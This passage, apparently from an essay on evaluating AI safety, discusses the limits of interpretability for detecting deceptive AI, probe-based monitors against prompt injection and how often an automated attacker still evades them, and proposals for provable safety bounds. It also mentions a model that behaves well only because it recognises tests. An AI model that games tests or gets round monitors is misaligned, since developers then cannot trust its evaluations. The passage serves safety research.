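Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, doubts that current research, in interpretability or elsewhere, will produce highly reliable ways to evaluate or monitor superintelligent systems. Nanda points out that interpretability methods make errors, that researchers have no correct answers to compare them with, and that proving the absence of deception is especially hard. Causal abstraction and compact proofs set stricter standards, but so far researchers have obtained proofs only for small networks.

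Nanda still recommends interpretability as one of several defences, because behaviour tests are unreliable too and each method may catch some of what the other misses. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda praised probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's activations, as a boring technique that works.

Anthropic already uses probes in this way. One screens all of Fable 5.1's traffic for cybersecurity content and passes anything suspicious to a second classifier. Others guard against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Anthropic tested these against a strong automated attacker in 40 coding scenarios. The probes were a valuable layer of defense, cutting the share of successful attempts from 57% to 13%. But they were a poor guarantee, because with 200 attempts per scenario, the attacker still succeeded at least once in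 36 of the 40.

Nanda's position fits the calculations above, though a developer needs to know a tool's miss rate only to rely on a clean result, not to act on a bad one. Interpretability can therefore justify stopping a release well before it can justify approving one. For example, if an inspection suggests that a model behaves well only because it recognises tests, the developer can suppress that recognition and see whether the behaviour gets worse. If it does, the developer has good reason to delay release, however many other flaws the tool may have missed.

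A stronger demand comes from Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues (2024), who called for quantitative safety guarantees in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Their approach needs a world model, which predicts how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, and a specification, which defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The result might have the form

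probability of an unacceptable effect ≤ ε.

Such a bound concerns what the system does, so it doesn't require an explanation of how the network reaches its decisions. It would also answer the developer's question more directly than a clean scan, since even a model with no hidden goals can cause harm by mistake. For a chemical plant's controller, engineers can model the pressure in a tank and specify a limit. But a chatbot's effects depend on how millions of people respond to what it writes, and nobody has a reliable mathematical model of that or an agreed formula for harm. If the world model leaves something out, the system can be dangerous even though the proof is valid, as with the gas alarm that stayed silent when the pump was off.
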